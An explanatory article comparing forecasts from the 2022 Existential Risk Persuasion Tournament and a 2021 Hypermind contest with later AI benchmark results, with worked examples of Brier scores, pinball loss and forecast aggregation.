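# How Tournament Forecasters' 2022 Predictions of AI Progress Compare with What Happened

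## Who made the forecasts, and what they were asked

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, 169 people predicted how fast artificial intelligence would advance and how likely it was to cause human extinction by 2100. Some had a proven record as forecasters, and the rest were specialists in particular risks. By mid-2025, enough results were in to show that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the proven forecasters more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, proven forecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, while the specialists had given 24.6%.

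The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate and useful, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of political forecasting, was among the organisers. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were about indicators that anyone could look up within three years, and others were about whether humanity would survive to the end of the century. FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on the near-term questions was associated with any particular view of the long-term ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument had not changed either side's views much. Accuracy could not be assessed until the outcomes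 of the near-term questions were known.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics. According to a post Bridget Williams wrote with FRI, some of the tournament's superforecasters had received the label in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. The others had finished at the top of later short-run tournaments held by Good Judgment Inc., the forecasting company that helped FRI recruit them. Superforecasters usually build their records on questions that resolve within about two years. In another post written with FRI, Rose Hadshar noted that there was limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical fields such as AI, or to forecasts that reach decades ahead.

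A domain expert is a tournament participant who specializes in the field a question is about. On the AI questions, the domain experts were the AI specialists. A specialist in pandemics was a non-domain expert on those questions but a domain expert on the pathogen questions.

FRI advertised for experts and wrote to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Independent analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history. Of the 80 people they chose, 32 were AI specialists, 15 studied long-run risks in general, 12 worked on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate.

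This way of recruiting favoured people who already took such threats seriously. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated advanced AI as one of the main dangers of the century. Williams warned readers not to take the biological-risk specialists as representative of their field. FRI recruited the AI specialists through the same channels, so the same caution presumably applies to them.

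The AI specialists' knowledge of the technology itself is harder to establish. One superforecaster, who described the contest afterwards in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the money and prestige on offer were too small to attract the very best people. But each participant met only a small fraction of the 169, and FRI says the sample included well-published AI researchers from leading academic and industrial labs. In a comment on a 2023 blog post about AI forecasts, one participant recalled skipping a question about AI exam scores because they already knew how GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, had done on the exam.

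FRI's publications give different sizes for the two groups. Hadshar's post reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams's reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures are correct. Hadshar's table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI catastrophe, more than the 80 in the text above it.

### From first forecast to final forecast

Participants first made forecasts on their own and were encouraged to write out their reasons. FRI then put them in online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each team of superforecasters then merged with a team of experts, and the members debated the questions again before entering new individual forecasts. Participants could also read what other teams had written. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before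 OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figures that FRI usually reports are medians from the final stage.

For the near-term AI questions, the dates of the forecasts matter more than the format. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had commissioned his own AI forecasts since 2021, wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that participants typically made their first forecast in July 2022 and their final one in October. Around the start of July, Google researchers announced Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics, which scored seven times the previous best on one of the tests the tournament asked about. Some participants made their first forecast without knowing this. By October everyone had had three months to learn about it and consider it, so the final forecasts are fairer to compare with the outcome.

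The months of discussion in between may have added less than their length suggests. The superforecaster who wrote the account of the contest thought the debate had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread it over too many questions. Each participant had to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) encouraged them to look at more. In comments below FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, other participants recalled waiting a week or longer for a reply and losing motivation as the summer went on. One commenter there cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

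Everyone had to answer the question on extinction from AI, but many of the near-term AI questions were optional for most people, so turnout was uneven. The *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* account reports that 33 superforecasters, five experts from other fields and two AI specialists answered the question about the largest amount of computation that anyone would use in an AI experiment. The "median domain expert" on that question is therefore the midpoint between two people's forecasts. The same writer suspected that being outnumbered put mild pressure on the experts to move towards the superforecasters' position.

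### Which questions have answers

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, meaning that their outcomes were known and they had been settled by their stated rules. FRI now counts 172 questions in the tournament, while participants remember 59. FRI presumably counts each date and each part of a question separately, since a single question could cover 2024 and 2030, or 2030, 2050 and 2100.

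A little over a fifth of the tournament's questions, 38 in all, have answers, and only some of those are about AI. The rest include questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. In some of the AI questions, forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare AI models, or the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the others, they predicted inputs to AI progress, such as the cost of training the largest models.

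### MATH, MMLU and QuALITY

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. For each one, the tournament's forecasters were asked to predict the state of the art, meaning the best score any AI system would have reached by a given date.

MATH is a collection of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce the answer itself rather than pick from a list. In an invented example, the model must find the probability that three rolls of a fair die add up to 5. Six of the 216 possible sequences do (three arrangements of 1, 1, 3 and three of 1, 2, 2), so the answer is 1/36. The arithmetic is simple, so the main difficulty is finding the right way to set up the count. A former gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored about 90% on a sample of such problems. The best AI systems had solved about 7% until Minerva reached 50% in the summer of 2022.

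MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. It tests breadth of knowledge more than long reasoning. An invented question in its style is "Which vitamin will a patient with a blocked bile duct have most trouble absorbing?", with vitamin C, vitamin B1, vitamin K and folate as the options. The answer is vitamin K, because the gut needs bile to absorb fats and the vitamins that dissolve in them. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. In mid-2022 the best published score was about 67.5%, from Chinchilla, a language model built by DeepMind. Steinhardt calculated that summer that a combination of Minerva and Chinchilla would score 74.2%.

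QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The model receives a story or article of several thousand words and answers four-option questions written by people who had read the whole piece. In an invented example, a ship's engineer discovers a leak in the first pages of a story and learns much later that the captain means to abandon part of the crew. The question is why the engineer told the captain that a pressure gauge was broken. No single sentence contains the answer, and searching for the word "gauge" turns up only the engineer's lie. When QuALITY was published, shortly before the tournament, the best model tested scored about 55% and human readers about 93%.

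Forecasters therefore had different trends to work from on the three tests. The record score on MATH had just jumped, and nobody could be sure whether it would jump again. MMLU scores had risen more steadily and had less room left to rise. QuALITY was new and had hardly any trend to extrapolate.

### How to read a median and a percentile

For questions about future test scores, the tournament asked forecasters for their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster's 95th percentile, for example, is the score they think the result has a 95% chance of staying below. A single predicted score, such as 70%, would not show whether the forecaster was nearly certain or guessing.

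Suppose a forecaster answers the MATH question for 2024 with 55%, 62%, 70%, 79% and 90%. The middle figure, 70%, is the median forecast, which means the forecaster thinks the true score is equally likely to be above or below it. The last figure, the 95th percentile, means the forecaster sees a 95% chance of a score below 90%. If the best system then scores 93%, the result is 23 points above the median and in a range to which the forecaster gave less than a 5% chance. A second forecaster with the same median but a 95th percentile of 97% would have missed by the same number of points but been much less surprised.

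"Median" can also describe a group's answers. If five forecasters give medians of 58%, 65%, 70%, 72% and 95%, the group median is 70%, the middle answer. The average is 72%, because the 95% answer raises it. A group median doesn't depend on how far the highest and lowest answers are from the rest, which matters a good deal for questions about very small probabilities. In the tournament's opening stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the superforecasters' final median was 0.0001%.

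### The long-run estimates at stake

The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by a given year. A companion question used a lower threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI. The table gives the group medians Hadshar reported for 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts.

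| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of humanity killed by AI, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The typical superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 260, and the typical AI expert put it at about 1 in 33, roughly eight times as high. FRI reported in 2023 that the median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts. The two groups differed more on AI, in percentage points, than on any other topic in the tournament.

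FRI could not reward participants for being right about 2100. For questions that resolve by 2030, the incentive was a score based on the outcome. For later dates, participants also had to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who did this best scored highest. This method can show who understands the other side's views, but the link between that skill and accuracy about distant events is unproven. That is why people mainly concerned about extinction are interested in a missed forecast of an exam score, though they disagree about how much it can reveal about forecasts of extinction. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

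## How the forecasts were scored, and the results on all 38 questions

About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so a 10% forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens. Researchers grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number, and average the scores over many questions.

### Yes/no questions

The best-known rule for scoring forecasts on yes/no questions is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

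In an invented example, two forecasters give probabilities of 2% and 10% that a certain country will test a nuclear weapon by the end of 2024. If no test takes place, their penalties are 0.02² = 0.0004 and 0.10² = 0.01. If there is a test, the penalties are 0.98² = 0.9604 and 0.90² = 0.81. The forecaster who answered 2% has a tiny advantage in the likely case and a larger disadvantage in the unlikely one.

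Under a good scoring rule, forecasters have nothing to gain by misreporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, illustrates the idea with the roll of a die, and the example also works for the Brier score. The true chance of rolling a four is about 17%. Over many rolls, a forecaster who reports 17% has an average penalty of 0.139, while one who reports 5% averages 0.153 and one who reports 30% averages 0.157. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, gives the linear score as a common rule that is not proper. Under that rule, forecasters receive the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who honestly reports 17% for the four would average 0.72 points per roll, and someone who reports 0% would average 0.83.

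Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.01%, their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.9801 and 0.9998. Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability instead, so the same forecasts would score −4.6 and −9.2. The difference matters for estimates as small as the tournament's figures for extinction from AI. If a yes/no question with forecasts of 0.38% and 3% resolves "no", the Brier penalties are 0.00001 and 0.0009, so it would take a great many such questions to show which forecaster was better.

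### Numerical questions

For a numerical question, each of the forecaster's percentiles can have its own penalty. The penalty is the distance between the percentile's value and the outcome, multiplied by the percentile written as a fraction if the outcome is higher than the value, or by one minus that fraction if it is lower. A 95th percentile therefore gets a penalty of 0.95 per point of error if it is too low, but only 0.05 if it is too high. Researchers call this penalty pinball loss, the S-score or the linear quantile score. The organisers of the student forecasting challenge described in *Learning to forecast* (2022) averaged it over five percentiles.

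The invented forecaster described earlier gave 55%, 62%, 70%, 79% and 90% for the 2024 record on MATH. Suppose the best system scores 93%.

| Percentile | Forecast | Distance from 93% | Multiplier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 55% | 38 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| 25th | 62% | 31 | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| 50th | 70% | 23 | 0.50 | 11.50 |
| 75th | 79% | 14 | 0.75 | 10.50 |
| 95th | 90% | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 |

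The average penalty is 6.90. A forecaster with the same answers except for a 95th percentile of 97% would have a penalty of 0.20 in the last row and an average of 6.37. The two averages are close because both forecasters' medians were 23 points too low. Someone who answered 75%, 82%, 88%, 93% and 97% would have an average of 1.27.

With these multipliers, forecasters again expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. If a forecaster raises the 95th percentile by one point, the penalty grows by 0.05 when the outcome is below it and shrinks by 0.95 when the outcome is above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the forecaster sees only a 5% chance of a higher outcome, the level that defines the 95th percentile.

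The same calculation can be done with an interval score, which shows the penalty for surprise more clearly. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper about AI systems that forecast, uses this score, which adds the width of a forecaster's range to a penalty for any outcome outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the range missed the outcome. The range from 55% to 90% is 35 points wide and missed by 3 points, so it scores 35 + 60 = 95. The range from 55% to 97% is 42 points wide and contains the outcome, so it scores 42. Lower scores are better. A forecaster can avoid the penalty by giving a very wide range, but each extra point of width adds a point to the score.

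FRI reported accuracy in standard deviations, but its summary of the results did not name the formula. The S-score is a likely candidate for the numerical questions. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers partly based at FRI, used it to grade percentile forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues) describes FRI's later test of forecasting ability, which also requires five percentiles.

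### Comparing scores across questions

Penalties for numerical forecasts are in the units of the question, such as percentage points for MATH or dollars per kilogram for the price of hydrogen. In a plain average, a large error on the hydrogen price could count for less than a small error on a test score. *Evolving with Open Worlds* therefore compares forecasters within each question and never averages the raw scores.

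Questions also vary in difficulty, so a participant who chose easy optional questions could look more skilled than they were. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) lists several corrections, the simplest of which is to standardise the scores. The researcher subtracts the average score on a question from each person's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose the average penalty on a MATH question is 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the average on a hydrogen question is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A forecaster with penalties of 5 and 1.4 is half a standard deviation better than average on MATH and half a standard deviation worse on hydrogen, so the two results cancel out.

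Standardised scores can hide an error that everyone shares. If all the participants predict about 70% and the best system scores 93%, the typical participant still gets an average score. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman recommended dividing errors by the average error of a simple method on past data. Under that method, a whole group can score badly. FRI instead compared participants with simple algorithms and reported how much probability they had given to what happened.

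### The probability given to a numerical outcome

"The probability given to the outcome" is clear for a yes/no question but needs a definition for a numerical one, because the chance of a score of exactly 85.0% is close to zero.

The probability a forecaster gave to a result could mean the probability of a band around that result, or the probability of a result at least that high. Many tournaments collect a separate probability for each band of possible values. Suppose the invented forecaster, with a 75th percentile of 79% and a 95th percentile of 90%, sees a result of 85%. The forecaster gave a 25% chance to results above 79% and a 5% chance to results above 90%. A straight line between those points gives a chance of about 14% for a result of 85% or more. The probability of a band depends on its width. It is about 18% for the band from 80% to 90%, but under 4% for the band from 84% to 86%.

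FRI did not define the phrase in its summary, but "at least this high" fits its figures better than "within a band" does. Domain experts gave a 43.5% probability to the result on QuALITY, the reading test. If that were the probability of a score within a band, either the band was very wide or the experts were remarkably sure of the score.

If this interpretation is right, the probabilities that a forecaster with accurate percentiles gives to "at least this high" should average 50%, not 100%, over many unrelated questions. Half of all results will fall above the forecaster's median and half below. The averages for the four AI tests are well below 50%, at 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for domain experts. But all four results depended on advances in the same kind of AI system, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated surprises would be.

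### Accuracy of people and of simple rules

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) separates three claims that people who praise superforecasters often treat as one: that skilled forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. On the tournament's 38 resolved questions, superforecasters clearly beat only the public.

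FRI found that superforecasters and domain experts had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it. However, 38 questions are too few to rule out a small difference in skill.

The public sample, made up of educated people who answered the same kind of questions, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Something that superforecasters and experts share, such as knowledge, practice or willingness to spend time on a question, seems to have helped a great deal.

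Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two mechanical forecasts. A no-change forecast predicts that the current value will persist, or that an event that has not yet happened will not happen by the deadline. Trend extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. FRI attributes the result to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that move slowly.

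A no-change forecast is hard to beat on unlikely events under the Brier score. For example, if 20 unrelated events each have a 3% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 3% for each. A no-change rule gives each one 0%. There is about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and the forecaster who said 3% gets a slightly worse one. If even one event happens, the forecaster scores better. So more than half the time, the rule would beat someone who knew the exact probabilities, even though it is useless to anyone who needs warning of rare events.

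On slow-moving quantities, human forecasters can do worse than a no-change forecast by expecting too much change. Someone who has read about a new technology or policy may predict a jump within two years, when construction and investment take longer. AI benchmarks were a clear exception. An October 2022 forecast that the MATH record would stay at Minerva's 50% would have missed by more than any forecast of improvement. The no-change rule's good overall record must therefore come from the other questions.

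### Combining the forecasts

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. If accuracy were normally distributed, that would put the median forecast at about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

Combining forecasts helps when people err in different directions. Suppose five people predict a score of 40%, 55%, 65%, 80% and 95%, and the result is 68%. Their average error is 16.6 points, while their median, 65%, is off by 3. If the result is 97%, all five were too low. The average error is 30 points and the median is off by 32, so combining the forecasts doesn't help.

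On the AI benchmarks, as in the second case, most participants were wrong in the same direction. The gain of one standard deviation is therefore only a limited reason to trust the tournament's group medians. It shows that taking the median removes much of the noise in individual judgments, but the median can't correct a mistaken belief that nearly everyone shares.

### Too much optimism about climate technology

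Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. In two questions, they forecast the cost of green hydrogen, which is hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity, and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air. FRI compared the median forecasts with the results for 2024.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
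|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the domain experts had predicted. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. The actual amount was so close to zero that a forecast of no growth would have been close.

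The participants expected too little from AI but too much from hydrogen and carbon capture, which is evidence against explaining the AI results by a general pessimism about technology. Both climate technologies depend on building expensive plants, while an AI lab can raise a test score by releasing a new model, though training the model may also require a lot of equipment. Participants may have underestimated how much this difference would matter over two years.

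The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both climate questions and on the AI tests, but they were further from the result on climate and closer on AI. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI did progress rapidly. If so, the experts' better results on AI are weaker evidence of greater insight than they first appear. Knowledge of the technology could also explain the AI results, and two climate questions are too few to decide between these explanations. The climate medians may also come from very few people, since the tournament had only nine climate specialists.

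### Equal overall, unequal on AI

The AI specialists did better on the benchmarks, but the two groups could still be almost equally accurate overall because the benchmarks were a small part of the total. If each of the four AI tests counted as one question, they made up about a tenth of the 38. As an invented example, suppose experts did better by 0.5 standard deviations on each of those four, and superforecasters did better by 0.06 standard deviations on each of the other 34. The experts' total advantage would be 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the superforecasters' would be 34 × 0.06 = 2.04, so their averages would be almost equal.

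The overall comparison also pools different domain experts, because each subject had its own. Equal accuracy across all subjects therefore does not show how accurate the AI specialists were, and a tournament with more AI questions and fewer climate questions could have ranked the groups differently.

The results on the AI questions are more relevant than the overall average for judging forecasts about AI, but there are far fewer AI questions. Most of the 38 questions were about subjects that changed slowly or events that never happened, so a person could score well overall by expecting little to change, without showing whether they could recognise a field that was about to move fast. This also limits FRI's finding that there was no consistent relationship between participants' overall accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

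## The 2021 contest to forecast MATH and MMLU scores

A year before the tournament, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned a smaller forecasting contest. Two of its benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, later appeared in the tournament. Within the first year, AI systems scored far higher on both than the experienced forecasters had predicted, an early sign that such forecasters expected too little from AI.

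### The questions and the prizes

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate forecasts. Steinhardt introduced it in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. Two of the six questions were about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. The other four were about benchmarks, and participants predicted the state of the art on each one for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

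Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest used two tests of computer vision. In Something Something v2, a model has to name the action in short videos of people handling everyday objects, for example distinguishing someone putting a cup on a table from someone pretending to. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, such as ships, dogs and trucks. Forecasters predicted "robust accuracy" on CIFAR-10, the share of pictures a model still labels correctly after an adversary has changed the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. Steinhardt treated this as a measure of safety, because a system fooled by such small changes is hard to rely on.

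Each of the six questions had $5,000 in prizes, for a total of $30,000. The organisers reserved most of the money for the later years, with $3,000 for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. If the questions split each year's money equally, the MATH question for 2022 offered $500, or about $8 per participant.

### A forecast that looked too high

When the contest opened in August 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The median forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

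Steinhardt was surprised that the last figure was so high. He had expected MATH to stay hard for AI in the near future, and he wasn't sure that his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He wrote that a system that solved more than half the problems would impress him. The forecast trend implied 80% by about 2028, which seemed "wild" to him. But he assumed the forecasters were right and began to expect faster progress.

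Eli Lifland, an experienced generalist forecaster who entered the contest, was less willing to defer to the other participants. He thought they expected too much progress on both MATH and MMLU, and he pointed out that anyone could join the crowd that Steinhardt trusted. Some specialists were even more pessimistic about AI. When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, at least one person told them that the test was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do.

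Steinhardt later suggested that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but the evidence for this is thin. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 review, found no comparable advance predictions from other researchers, only Steinhardt's impression that he had expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he acknowledged that the expert "forecasts" he had in mind came from informal hallway conversations, where people may think less carefully than when they have to write down a number that someone will check.

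### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The forecasters expected the MATH record to rise by about 6 percentage points in the first year, but it rose by 43. They expected the MMLU record to rise by about 7 points from 49.8%, but it rose by nearly 18.

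Both results fell outside the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability. If their ranges had been accurate and the four benchmarks unrelated, there would have been about a 5% chance of two or more results falling outside. But the MATH and MMLU results were related, as were those on the tournament's AI tests, because large language models set the records on both benchmarks. The results on the two vision tests were within the range that the forecasters had considered plausible.

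### How Minerva reached 50%

The MATH result came from Minerva, the Google model that also surprised some tournament participants. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence.

Google's researchers made Minerva by further training PaLM, Google's existing general-purpose language model, on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text (a token is a word or part of a word). Minerva wrote out a step-by-step solution to each problem instead of giving only the answer. The researchers had it attempt each problem many times and used the most common final answer as its response.

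The invented die problem described earlier, whose correct answer is 1/36, shows why this voting helps. Suppose the model writes 20 solutions, of which six end in 1/36, four in 1/108, three in 5/216 and the other seven in seven different wrong answers. A solution picked at random is right only 30% of the time, but the most common answer is correct. Voting fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. If most of its solutions didn't count the different orders in which the three numbers can come up, the most common answer would be 1/108.

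Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, gives figures for how much voting contributed. A medium-sized version of Minerva, with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved about 28% of the problems with a single attempt each and about 43% with voting. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored about 7 points higher with voting, reaching 50%. Voting therefore added roughly twice as much as making the model nearly nine times larger. The medium-sized version produced a correct solution within 256 attempts for at least 68% of the problems, so a better way of choosing among the attempts could have raised the score further.

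The 2021 forecasters had little of this information. The only published MATH scores at the time apparently came from two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step solutions or voting. But because so few people had tried the test, and only with simple methods, scores could jump. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. One commenter on the 2022 results argued, admittedly with hindsight, that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance.

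The timing of Minerva's release also affected how bad the forecast looked. If the question had resolved one day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters would have scored well for 2022 despite being just as wrong about where the field was heading. Benchmark records often stay flat for months and then jump, so the result on any single date depends partly on when a lab publishes.

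### Slower progress on robustness

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only result to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that the abilities of AI systems were improving quickly while their safety properties improved slowly.

One benchmark in one year is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the shortfall was under 4 points and within the forecasters' range. Later evidence about other systems is consistent with it, however. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, reports that adversarial robustness was "not improving much" and that the practical gains came from separate models that developers add as safeguards. But the review is about AI systems in general, not about recognising altered photographs.

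The robustness result also shows that the forecasters did not underestimate progress in every area of AI. Their two large errors were on tests where language models set the record, and language models also set the record on all the AI benchmarks in the tournament.

### The results for 2023, 2024 and 2025

By 30 June 2023 the MATH record had risen to 69.6%, more than three times the 21% forecasters had predicted in 2021. Researchers at OpenAI set this record with a version of GPT-4 they had trained further on mathematics. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* explains that they scored about 10 points higher with a better method of choosing among many solutions, but that this result did not count because they had trained the system on data the rules excluded.

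GPT-4 also set the MMLU record, at 86.4%. It had no special training for the test, but its prompt included five sample questions with answers. Under the contest's rules, as reproduced in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a score counted only if the developers had not trained the model specifically on MMLU data and had reported the score in a paper or through an official channel such as a company blog. They did not have to release the model to the public.

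Steinhardt reviewed the results for 2022 and 2023. There seems to be no published review for 2024 or 2025, so the outcomes for those years have to come from other records. Metaculus users copied the contest's questions to Metaculus, but the copies lack those outcomes. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* has a settled result for 2023 but only forecasts for the two later dates. The copy of the MMLU question closed in June 2025 and still had no result that November.

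The best substitute for MATH is a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, in which Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the record at the start of 2025. It resolved at 94.8%. Because a record can't fall, this result and the one for June 2023 limit what the record could have been in the missing years.

| 30 June | Median forecast in 2021 | Best MATH score | How the score is known |
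|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt's review |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | Steinhardt's review |
| 2024 | 31% | 69.6% to 94.8% | Between the records of June 2023 and January 2025 |
| 2025 | 52% | 94.8% or more | At least the record of January 2025 |

The limits assume that Barnett's question and the contest counted the same kinds of result, which is not certain. In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool that let it write and run programs. In the comments on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH said that such results should not count, because the original competitions ban calculators and many of their problems become easy for anyone who can run a script that tries 1,000 possible answers. Other commenters replied that the Metaculus version of the question contained no such ban. The dispute makes little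 difference to the verdict on the 2021 forecasts, because even without such a tool, the record for June 2024 was at least 38 points above the forecast.

The 2025 result was at least 42 points above the median forecast. The forecasters' range for that year was about 40% to 60%. By then MATH had become so easy for the best models that developers often reported scores on just 500 of its problems instead, and at least one model solved 97.3% of those.

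The record of MMLU scores is less precise for the last two years. The June 2024 score must have been at least 86.4%, which GPT-4 had already reached, and by early 2025 the best models scored above 90%.

These later results add less evidence against the forecasters than they might appear to in the table, because most of the errors there come from one mistake. The forecasters expected AI to solve half the problems about three years later than it did. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already higher than the 2021 forecasts for 2023 and 2024, so those two were certain to be too low. It was also close to the forecast for 2025.

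Hypermind took new forecasts in the summer of 2022, after the first results were public. These are a better test of the forecasters because they show whether the forecasters learned from the first results. The new forecasts did well on MATH, where the 2023 result fell inside their range. On MMLU, the median forecast for June 2023 was about 72.5% shortly after the first results came out, lower than Steinhardt's figure of 74.2% for Minerva and Chinchilla combined. The actual result was 86.4%, far above the range of the forecasts when they closed in August, so the Hypermind forecasters had badly underestimated MMLU two years in a row.

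### Whether the contest's design was to blame

Participants' most serious complaint about the contest was that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be. The limit varied from question to question. Lifland wrote in 2021 that he would have made all his forecasts wider if he could. In his notes on MMLU he asked, "Why is the max SD [standard deviation] so low???"

Such a limit could easily have mattered for MMLU. In an invented example, a bell-shaped forecast is centred on 57.1%. If the interface allows a standard deviation of at most 4 points, the 95th percentile is at most 63.7%, and the actual result of 67.5% is very surprising. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the 95th percentile would be 68.6%, and the result would fall inside the 90% range. Lifland estimated a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the result inside his own 90% range.

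Extra width would have helped much less on MATH. A bell curve centred on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to put its 95th percentile at 50.3%, and nearly 30% of the curve would then be below zero, an impossible score. A forecaster who took a score of 50% seriously would have needed a lopsided forecast, with most of the probability at low scores and a long tail of high ones, which the interface also didn't allow. But Lifland hadn't used all the width available to him on this question, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have chosen any shape.

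Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. They earned a high hourly rate and used different software that let them draw any distribution. They forecast the MATH record in 2026, and the 50.3% that Minerva scored in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. This means they thought there was about a 75% chance that the record would still be lower than that in 2026. They gave no forecast for 2022, but they would presumably have thought a score that high was much less likely by then. Poor software, low pay and inexperience therefore can't fully explain the error on MATH.

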